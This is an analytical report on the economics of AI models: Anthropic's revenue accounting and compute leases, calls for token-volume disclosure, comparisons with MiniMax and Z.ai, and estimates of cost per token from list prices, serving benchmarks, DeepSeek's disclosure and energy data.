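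Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25. A seller that books the sale gross reports $100 of revenue and a $25 expense, while one that books it net reports $75 of revenue. The profit is the same, but revenue, growth and margins can differ considerably. If 40% of Anthropic's sales worked like this and it booked them gross, switching to net booking alone would reduce its revenue by 10%. Its third-quarter revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to $1.55.

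The cloud companies' commissions also lower the gross margin. They are a cost of making the sale but not a computing cost, so a margin based on compute alone leaves them out. In this example, commissions would reduce an 85% margin on compute to 75%. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each cloud company or how much it pays each one, so outsiders can't make the correction themselves.

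Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's is particularly difficult because, before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of its models. A $100 sale through Microsoft added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while a $100 sale through Amazon could add up to $100 to Anthropic's. Anyone estimating how much customers spend on each company's models would need to adjust for this first.

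The accounts will also become harder to compare over time, because Anthropic is changing how it obtains chips. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it is increasingly leasing the equipment, with $161 billion in five-year leases tied to the chip designer Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like equipment purchases and spread the cost over time.

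The effect can be large if a lease counts as a purchase financed by a loan. At an interest rate of 8%, a five-year lease with payments of $100 million a year would put the equipment in the accounts at about $400 million. Each year's operating costs would include a fifth of that, or $80 million. The rest of the payments would be interest, which appears below the operating result. If Anthropic had moved all its computing to leases like this, with the same payments, its third-quarter compute line would have been 20% lower and its revenue per dollar of compute $2.15 instead of $1.72. For an ordinary operating lease, the full payments would stay in operating costs.

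Most of this effect is still to come. The Broadcom leases average $32 billion a year over five years, compared with an annual rate of $39 billion for all of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter. Deliveries under one deal, a $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips that investors announced on 26 October, don't start until 2027. Anyone projecting Anthropic's compute spending beyond 2026 should therefore add back the interest on leased equipment, because otherwise part of any apparent gain in efficiency could be a change in accounting.

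### The case for disclosing token volumes

Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers, or its revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want the SEC to require these figures from AI developers. They argue that investors can't otherwise judge whether the computing capacity Anthropic has ordered will earn a return. Anthropic also doesn't report how much of that capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much is in use.

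Strauss and O'Reilly model their proposal on oil and gas reporting. The SEC already requires producers to report how much they extract, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel, using common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want the same for tokens, including a common definition of a token so that companies' figures are comparable. By contrast, they think the SEC could get most of the missing information about Anthropic's cloud partners under existing rules. In their view, the missing contracts with the companies that sell Anthropic computing already fall under a rule on agreements that a business substantially depends on.

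Strauss and O'Reilly argue that ordinary shareholders will have little power to demand information after the share sale. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust will choose four of the seven directors. Strauss and O'Reilly also expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other AI companies that go public.

Investors had asked for some of the same information. 22V Research reported in September that most of them wanted the average price per million tokens. The firm argued that a low average would be reassuring because prices would have less room to fall.

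One objection to publishing cost per token is that a competitor who knew Anthropic's cost could work out how far to cut prices to put Anthropic under pressure. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the margins already in the filing to set its prices. Oil producers face less of this problem because they mostly sell at a market price that no single producer sets.

A second difficulty is that tokens are much less uniform than barrels of oil. Tokenizers differ between companies, and even within one company, cached input costs much less than output. Suppose a company charges 30 cents per million tokens for cached input and an average of $10 for everything else. If cached input rises from half of all tokens to 90%, as it might when customers switch from chatting to using agents, the average price falls from $5.15 to $1.27. An investor could easily mistake that for a price war. Separate figures for cached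 input, other input and output would largely solve this problem, whereas a common definition of a token would not.

Token volumes would help modellers estimate the average price customers pay after discounts, which list prices don't show. They would be less useful for estimating cost. Dividing the total compute expense by the number of tokens would include spending on research, so if a third of computing serves customers, the result would be three times the true cost of serving them. To calculate the cost of a token, outsiders also need a reliable split between research and serving. That split would be valuable even without token volumes, and it would reveal less to competitors.

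### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese prospectuses show that a company can publish the split. Epoch AI used them, together with the leaks about Anthropic, to compare how three developers spent their money:

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025, from leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million | $4,500 million |
| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million | $9,700 million |
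| Research compute | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) | $4,100 million (42%) |
| Inference | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) | $2,700 million (28%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) | $2,900 million (30%), with other costs |
| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) | – |

The percentages are of total expenses, which include share-based pay but exclude financing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities. The periods differ, so the percentages are easier to compare than the amounts.

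The Anthropic column needs correcting now that the audited total is available. If training cost $4.1 billion, it was 32% of the $12.65 billion in expenses. If all the compute missing from the leaks was also for research, the share was 37%. Either way, Epoch AI's 42% was too high, mainly because the leaks left out much of the spending on things other than compute.

Epoch AI cites a prospectus page for almost every figure from the Chinese companies, so readers can check them. Revenue, total expenses and staff costs are on pages numbered with a Roman "I", which in a Hong Kong prospectus usually marks the accountants' report. The compute figures are on ordinary pages, where each company discusses its own results. These figures may well come from the same accounts, but the companies chose the categories. For example, Z.ai's research compute excludes hardware the company owns, so its 59% is a minimum.

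Research compute was by far the largest expense at both MiniMax and Z.ai. For every dollar spent on inference, MiniMax spent $3.70 on research compute and Z.ai spent $20. Anthropic spent about $1.50 in 2025, if the leaks were right, and more than $2 in the first half of 2026, if less than a third of its computing served customers. These ratios differ too much for a modeller to apply one company's split to another.

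The number of customers probably explains much of the difference. A developer must do a lot of research before it can sell anything, while inference grows with sales. MiniMax's research compute cost 2.7 times its revenue, and Z.ai's cost 6.8 times. Anthropic's cost roughly 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026, if the 85% margin estimate is right. At MiniMax's or Z.ai's ratio, Anthropic's research compute would have cost several times as much as its entire compute bill.

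The companies' margins are also hard to compare. Subtracting inference costs from revenue gives a margin of 28% for MiniMax and 67% for Z.ai, but Z.ai did not necessarily run its models more cheaply. If a customer installs a model on its own machines, the developer earns revenue and the customer pays for the chips.

Comparing computing costs with staff costs is more reliable because it avoids the split. Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, according to a TechRadar report that Dina cites, so it spent 5.8 times as much on computing as on staff. The ratio was 3.8 at MiniMax and 2.7 at Z.ai in their 2025 periods, though Z.ai's would be higher if its figures included the hardware it owns.

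## List prices as a stand-in for the cost of running models

Developers publish what they charge for inference but seldom what it costs them, so many modellers treat the price as the cost. They usually use the API price, which is what a developer charges by the token when other companies' software sends requests to a model. API prices are public and cover almost every model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 of them for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. But a price also includes the seller's profit or loss, so it can change while the cost stays the same.

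### Current list prices

The Claude prices below, in dollars per million tokens, are from late 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. The last row is Epoch AI's figure for the median price that competing hosts charged in July 2024 for an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The blended price assumes three input tokens for every output token, a common convention in price studies.

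| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 | $2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | – | – | – | $3.50 |

Each Claude model's input and output prices are exactly twice those of the model below it. The costs of running the models are unlikely to double so exactly, so Anthropic probably sets prices at least partly by what customers will pay. The cached prices also suggest this, because if Anthropic earned the same margin on every kind of token, Fable would cost four times as much as Sonnet to run on new text but exactly the same on cached text.

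Prices can also stay the same while models change. The Opus line kept its price of $5 for input and $25 for output from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from the software vendor eesel. The models in that range probably did not all cost the same to run.

### What a price implies about cost

A modeller can get from a price to a cost only by knowing the gross margin, at least roughly:

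**cost = price paid × (1 − gross margin)**

Suppose customers pay the full blended price of $8 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. Serving those tokens costs $4.80 at a gross margin of 40% and $2.40 at 70%, so knowing that the margin lies in that range gives the cost to within a factor of two. If nothing is known about the margin, the cost could even exceed $8, because companies sometimes sell at a loss.

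The same error in the assumed margin distorts the cost estimate more when the margin is high. Assuming 50% when the true margin is 40% makes the estimated cost 17% too low, but assuming 90% when it is 80% makes the estimate 50% too low. Anthropic's margin was estimated at 30–41% in 2025 and around 80% in the first half of 2026, so a price of $8 would imply a cost of roughly $5 in the first period and $1.60 in the second. A company's margin is an average over all its products, and the margin on one model could be quite different.

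### Discounts for cached and batched tokens

The price in the formula is what customers pay, which is often far below the list price. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, which it can answer later. Reading cached input costs 10% of the normal input price on most Claude models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. Putting text into the cache costs 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. Customers can combine the batch and cache discounts, and large customers can negotiate further ones.

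Take an agent session on Opus 5.5 in which 90% of the tokens are cached input, 6% are new input that goes into the five-minute cache, and 4% are output. The average price per million tokens is

**(0.90 × $0.20) + (0.06 × $5) + (0.04 × $20) = $1.28**

That is less than a sixth of the blended $8. At a 40% margin the cost is 77 cents, and at a 70% margin it is 38 cents. Using $8 as the cost would give an estimate 10 to 21 times too high, with most of the error coming from assuming the wrong mix of tokens.

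The batch discount gives slight evidence about Anthropic's margin. If Anthropic doesn't lose money on batch requests, serving them costs at most half the list price. This limit doesn't apply to urgent requests, which probably cost more to serve because they can't wait until demand is low.

Two indexes track what customers pay on average. In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) reports for Axios that a volume-weighted price index from the data firm Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to under $1 in October. The other index, from the corporate spending management company Ramp, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It fell 48% from its February peak of $1.22, to about 63 cents.

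The people Phillips interviewed gave three reasons: customers moved to cheaper models, agents reused more cached text, and developers cut their prices. Only the price cuts would show up in list prices. Zhu's index of list prices, adjusted for the models' capability, was roughly flat from January to July 2026, though that period only partly overlaps with the fall in the other two indexes.

Over the same year, GPU rental prices rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the industry's costs exceed its prices by a growing amount, but that doesn't follow from the two trends alone. If rental prices rise by half while better software and smaller models triple the number of tokens a chip handles in an hour, the chip cost per token halves. The two trends do show that token prices don't simply follow chip prices.

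### Subscriptions, free users and price wars

Many users don't pay API prices. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription who uses 10 million tokens a month pays $2 per million, while someone who uses 1 million pays $20 per million. A subscription fee therefore doesn't show what a token costs unless usage is also known. Free users pay nothing but still use chips. Multiplying all of a company's tokens by its list prices therefore overstates its revenue, and a margin that covers only paying users, such as OpenAI's "compute margin", understates the company's costs.

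A company may also accept thin margins or losses to win customers. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that when a new model comes out, billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another in a month. When customers switch this easily, companies are tempted to cut prices whether or not their costs have fallen. Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

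Outsiders have trouble telling whether a price fell because the model became cheaper to run or because the provider accepted a smaller margin. Epoch AI thought shrinking margins might explain some of the price falls it measured in 2025, but it found no clear evidence of this and didn't model margins. Zhu warns that in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing, list prices "may sit far from cost".

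### Reasoning tokens and new tokenizers

A model usually has the same list price per token at every reasoning setting, and higher settings raise the user's bill by using more tokens. The price per token is a fair guide to the cost of running the model at any setting, because a hidden reasoning token takes about as much computation as a visible one.

A new tokenizer also makes per-token prices harder to compare, because it changes how much text a token holds. Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic said its new tokenizer could turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content.

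Others measured larger increases. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found 32–34% more tokens on prompts of over 10,000 tokens and 42–45% more on shorter ones. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, compared Anthropic's token counts with its own before and after the change rather than counting the same texts with both tokenizers, so differences in what customers sent could have affected the result. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison counted the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 and got 7,335 tokens with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the old one, an increase of 46%. So a flat correction of 30% is about right for long prompts but too low for many short ones.

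If a user's text produced a third more tokens, processing it cost a third more, even though the list price stayed the same. The list price later fell by 20% with Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 uses the same tokenizer, that text still costs about 6% more than it did on Opus 4.6 (0.8 × 1.33 = 1.06). Anthropic's computing also grows with the number of tokens, so the extra tokens didn't necessarily raise its margin.

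### Why studies disagree about how fast prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. This cost could fall because the price per token fell or because models used fewer tokens. It fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023.

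The rate of decline varied widely around the average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest for newly reached scores, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall comes from shrinking margins rather than cheaper computation.

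A forecaster should therefore consider how old a capability is. If AI reached it two years ago, three more years of falling prices would make it about 2,200 times cheaper at 13-fold a year, or about 100 times cheaper at 4.7-fold a year.

Epoch AI's 2025 study found a much wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It used six benchmarks and treated each record score as a threshold. For each threshold, it fitted a trend to the prices of models that reached at least that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It used prices per token and excluded reasoning models because they use many more tokens.

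The estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on which score a model has to match. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI's published prices imply that the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's score of 50% fell about 47-fold a year, while the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% fell about 880-fold a year. The three-point difference between those scores is about the size of the random error in such scores.

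Both trends end in December 2024 with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, at 12 cents per million tokens. The first starts at $15 in November 2023 and the second at $7.50 in May 2024. The price fell about 60-fold over the seven months of the second trend, and the 880-fold figure comes from extending that pace to a full year. The second trend is also based on just four models, the minimum Epoch AI required.

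The estimated annual fall also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites results from *Cost-of-Pass* that put it at 24.5-fold on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024 competition. According to Zhu's summary, *The Price of Progress* itself estimates an annual fall of 5- to 10-fold.

Zhu's estimate is far lower than any of these. Zhu combined list prices with a capability score for each model, calculated from many benchmarks, and estimated that the typical price of a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The list prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, so nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the improvement came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini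 entered the data.

| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question for a given score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Typical list price for a given capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | List price of an unchanged model | 1.07-fold |

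Part of the gap between Zhu and the others comes from the difference between a typical buyer and one who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu found that even the lowest price per token fell only 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025. The rest probably comes from differences in period and score level, and from models using fewer tokens per question, which a price per token doesn't reflect.

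All these studies measure what users pay. None of them shows how fast the provider's cost fell.

### Falling prices and rising bills

A fixed capability can get cheaper while users spend more on each task. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes both trends in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly, but reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, so people who want the best results have a reason to keep spending. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the price of a given level of performance fell.

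Prices at the top of the market have fallen much less than studies of fixed capability might suggest. The blended price per million tokens was $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $16 for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Tasks also use more tokens now. A thousand tokens from GPT-4 cost about 4 cents, while an agent that uses 100 million tokens on Opus 5.5, with the mostly cached mix from the earlier example, costs $128.

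It is unclear whether the typical cost per task is rising or falling after adjusting for the models' growing capability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records their prices, counted the tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks in July or August 2026. Zhu multiplied those counts by list prices and adjusted for capability in three ways. The cost per task rises 36% a year in one version, more than doubles each year in another, and falls 38% a year in the third, but all three results are consistent with no change. The main weakness is that Zhu had only one token count per model and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a finding about cost per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

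According to Phillips, Ramp's data showed businesses using more tokens in August and September 2026 while their total spending on them stayed flat. To estimate the cost of automating work that AI can already do, a modeller should use the falling price of a fixed level of capability. For work that only the newest models can do, recent bills for similar tasks are a better starting point.

### Open-weight models as a guide to cost

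When several companies host the same open-weight model, a host that charges far more than its costs risks losing customers to the others. Margins should therefore vary less than they do for a closed model with a single seller. *Inference economics of language models* found that hosts charged less than twice the chip rental cost for two Llama 3 models. If the same were true of Llama 3.1 405B, and hosts weren't selling at a loss, its price of $3.50 would put the cost between $1.75 and $3.50. For a closed model whose margin could be anywhere from 30% to 85%, the highest possible cost is almost five times the lowest.

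Open-weight models also make it easier to follow costs over time, because the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, the price of the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 20 cents per million tokens in December 2023 to 13 cents in April 2024, and that of the next size up fell from 35 cents to 22 cents. Since the models didn't shrink, these falls of over a third in four months must have come from cheaper chips, better software or thinner margins. In Zhu's later data, the prices of unchanged models fell by only 7% a year. If a seller keeps its price fixed while the cost of serving the model falls, its margin grows and the list price becomes a steadily worse guide to cost.

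Prices for open-weight models are also imperfect estimates of running costs. Hosts, like developers, can sell at a loss to attract customers. Some hosts store the parameters in a less precise format to save memory, so the cheapest offer may be for a slightly worse model. A small host may also have too few users to fill its batches, which makes its cost per token higher than a large developer's would be for the same model.

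The hardest step is applying the result to a closed model, because the cost of a token depends heavily on how many parameters the model uses. The price of an open-weight model is good evidence of what it costs to run a model of known size, but using it to estimate the cost of running Claude or GPT requires guessing the model's undisclosed size.

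## Cost per token worked out from hardware and energy

A modeller can also estimate the cost of inference by dividing the hourly cost of the hardware by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. Unlike an estimate based on prices, this excludes the seller's profit. The hourly cost is fairly easy to find, but the number of tokens is much harder because the same chip can process 30 times as many in one setting as in another.

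### The formula

The formula in Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* is

**cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour ÷ 3,600 ÷ tokens per second per chip × 1,000,000**

The hourly cost depends on whether the provider owns or rents the chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.17 an hour in July 2026, and a newer GB300 at $2.31. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the H100's cost per token would be 71% higher.

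The formula also assumes the chip is always busy with paid work. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls the share of serving capacity that paid traffic uses "billable utilization". Dividing the cost by this share accounts for idle time and free users.

### What determines the number of tokens

Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slow down each user's answer. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed of each user's answer from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. If the chip costs $2 an hour, that raises the cost from 9 cents to $2.78 per million tokens.

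Estimating speed from a chip's data sheet tends to make inference look too cheap. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, and Z.ai's GLM-5 model needs about 42 gigabytes of parameters per token in an 8-bit format, so in theory a single user should get about 1,500 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis measured 494 with software designed for very fast answers, and the best result with conventional software in the same format was 136. Much of the gap comes from tiny delays as the chip starts and finishes thousands of separate steps.

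Long conversations also limit the batch size. The chip keeps intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess it for every new token. Once these caches fill the memory, the provider can't add more users, even if the chip could do more arithmetic. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that, for this reason, run far below their limits for both arithmetic and memory speed.

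*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that a server with eight B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of cached text while running DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with 22 million on eight B200s. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's parameters take up the same amount on both, so most of the extra memory is free for cached conversations.

Input tokens cost less than output tokens because the chip must reread the parameters and the user's cache for every output token. Cached input costs even less, since the chip only has to store or fetch earlier results.

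### DeepSeek's serving disclosure

DeepSeek published a day's figures for the service running its V3 and R1 models at the end of February 2025. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service used an average of 226.75 servers over 24 hours, each with eight H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the same as in its training figures:

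**226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072 a day**

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* records that the servers processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. The average cost was therefore about 11 cents per million tokens.

The average combines input tokens with output tokens, which cost about five times as much. A server handled about 73,700 tokens a second when reading input and 14,800 when writing output. At $16 per server-hour, input cost 6 cents per million tokens and output cost 30 cents. Multiplying these costs by the day's tokens gives $87,115, almost exactly the published total. The figures are consistent, but they all come from DeepSeek.

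More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, was already in the cache. If cached tokens cost nothing, a million tokens of new input cost 14 cents and a million tokens of output cost about twice that.

Training utilisation is a poor guide to inference. Both models use 37 billion parameters per token, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter. At the speeds above, each chip therefore performed about 137 trillion operations a second while writing output, compared with 343 trillion when DeepSeek pretrained V3 on the same type of chip. Applying the training speed to output would give a cost estimate 60% too low.

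DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 that day if it had sold every token at R1's prices. Its widely quoted "545%" is the profit divided by the cost:

**($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 = 545%**

A gross margin divides the same profit by revenue instead, which gives 84.5%.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower than its theoretical revenue. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists DeepSeek's reasons: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night. DeepSeek didn't publish the actual amount. If it was a quarter of the theoretical revenue, the gross margin was 38%. The service would have lost money if actual revenue was below 15.5% of the theoretical revenue.

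The cost of $87,072 is also low for a typical provider. Wenxuecity (2025) explains that DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service, so the figure includes only the servers in use. A company that paid for the peak of 278 servers all day would have spent $106,752, or 23% more. DeepSeek's answers were also slow, at 20–22 tokens a second, and the average context was only about 5,000 tokens. Faster answers or longer contexts would have raised the cost.

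### Public serving benchmarks

SemiAnalysis runs the best-known public tests of serving cost and launched the first version in October 2025. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) explains that serving software improves every day, so a single test soon goes out of date. SemiAnalysis therefore reruns the tests continually on Nvidia and AMD chips. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the cost of running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on Nvidia's B200 fell fivefold in two months, to 2 cents per million tokens.

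In February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) presented the second version of the benchmark, which had by then been renamed. The early tests sent separate requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Such requests imitate an agent poorly, because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step.

SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX in August 2026 to measure this kind of work. It uses 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes the method. The recordings keep the length and timing of each request but replace the text with made-up tokens. Simulated users then replay the sessions, waiting for each answer and pausing for as long as the original agent spent using its tools. After a warm-up, the test measures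 the system for an hour. SemiAnalysis repeats this with different numbers of users to show how cost changes with response speed.

The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, published its best AgentX results for three Chinese open-weight models in September 2026. It kept only setups in which output stayed above 50 tokens a second even for slower users:

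| Model | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Cost of all chips per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 GB300s | 83,000 | $27.72 | 0.8 cents |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 B300s | 70,000 | $4.52 | 0.9 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 16 GB300s | 11,800 | $36.96 | 5.4 cents |

V4 Pro appears to be 14 times cheaper to run per token than DeepSeek's service was in early 2025, mostly because cached input makes up about 96% of the tokens in AgentX but made up 44% in DeepSeek's traffic. Without the cached tokens, the cost was 20 cents per million for the 2025 service and at least 18 cents for V4 Pro. The technology did improve, since V4 Pro is a larger model and handles much longer contexts at more than twice the response speed, but the size of the improvement can't be worked out from these totals.

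vLLM also compares these costs with what the same tokens would cost at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5. V4 Pro comes out 106 times cheaper and Kimi K3 14.6 times. Neither ratio is an estimate of Anthropic's margin, because one side is the cost of running one model and the other is the price of a different one.

Other benchmarks measure slightly different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* divides the number of tokens by rental prices, not ownership costs, and counts cached input. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London, includes the time agents spend waiting for tools. Its developers found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

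*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index rates chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as their arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that, by this measure, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP would have underestimated the growth in capacity for agents by 43%. The index measures performance, so calculating a cost per token from it still requires an hourly price.

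### How benchmarks differ from live traffic

Cost per token is lower in a benchmark than in a live service on the same hardware. The benchmark has no overnight drop in demand, and it starts with users' earlier text already in the cache. Real providers also need spare capacity for sudden surges and equipment failures.

The AgentX sessions come from one company's staff using one programming tool, and SemiAnalysis kept only sessions with at least 20 requests. They represent long coding sessions reasonably well, but are a poor match for a chatbot that mostly gets short questions. Many systems also save time by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them. The speed gain depends on how often the guesses are right, which can't be measured realistically on made-up text, so SemiAnalysis takes the success rate from a separate test.

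Published results also tend to come from carefully chosen settings. According to vLLM, limiting how much of one long input the system processed at a time raised V4 Pro's tokens per chip on B300s by up to 93%. A provider that missed this setting could have paid almost twice as much per token. Other settings save money in ways that customers might not accept. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that increased V4 Pro's output by 141% but raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. They expect most services for agents to keep 90% of these waits below 5 seconds.

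Readers also need to check which chips a result includes. Many providers use some chips to read input and others to write output. SemiAnalysis warns that, for these setups, it calculates its DeepSeek R1 figures by dividing tokens by the number of chips in only one group. If eight chips read input and four write output, counting only the four makes the output seem to need a third of the hardware the service uses.

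### Energy per request

Energy figures are another possible starting point, and Google has published the most detailed one. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. They measured the power of machines serving real users:

| Part of the system | Wh per prompt |
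|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The figure includes the smaller models that sort and route prompts. It leaves out training, data storage, the user's own device and the networks outside Google's data centres. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Many earlier studies had used similarly narrow limits.

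Elsworth and colleagues calculated Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt in an unusual way. They ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A very long prompt therefore affects the figure only through its model's average. They chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which is also why 0.24 Wh is the wrong number for estimating Google's total. If 90 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and another ten used 5 Wh each, the mean would be 0.72 Wh, about three times the median.

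Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman didn't explain what this covered or how OpenAI measured it. Altman's figure is an average and Google's is a median, so comparing them doesn't show that Gemini was more efficient than ChatGPT. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure, 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

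Such figures also go out of date quickly. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models.

Agents use far more energy than chatbots. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found from a history of his own agent use that his median prompt took about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, according to Fast Company Middle East. The article puts this at 150 kilowatt-hours, which must be a misprint for watt-hours, since 600 times 0.24 Wh is 144 Wh. One person's habits are weak evidence about the average user, but a large gap is to be expected because a single instruction can set off dozens of model calls, often with long inputs. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimated that a query with 10,000 tokens of input would use about 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh. If the input stays in the cache, the energy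 to read it is used only once.

Electricity is a small part of what any of these requests cost. A million median Gemini prompts use 240 kilowatt-hours, which cost $36 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price is roughly the low end of average US prices since 2000 in Ostrovsky's data. Spreading Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre over five years at full power gives a hardware cost of 87 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $208 for the million prompts.

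Even an electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour is probably too high for a large data centre, because Epoch AI's figure for all yearly running costs comes to only about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore at most about a tenth of the total cost, so an error in its price hardly affects the cost of a token. On the same assumptions, Hausfather's median agent prompt would cost about 15 cents to serve, including at most 1.5 cents for electricity.

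### A range for a closed model

The biggest unknown in estimating the cost per token of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2 is the model itself. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 because they believe the models are similar in size. But size is only a rough guide to cost. Kimi K3 has less than twice as many parameters as V4 Pro, yet it costs seven times as much per token on the same type of chip.

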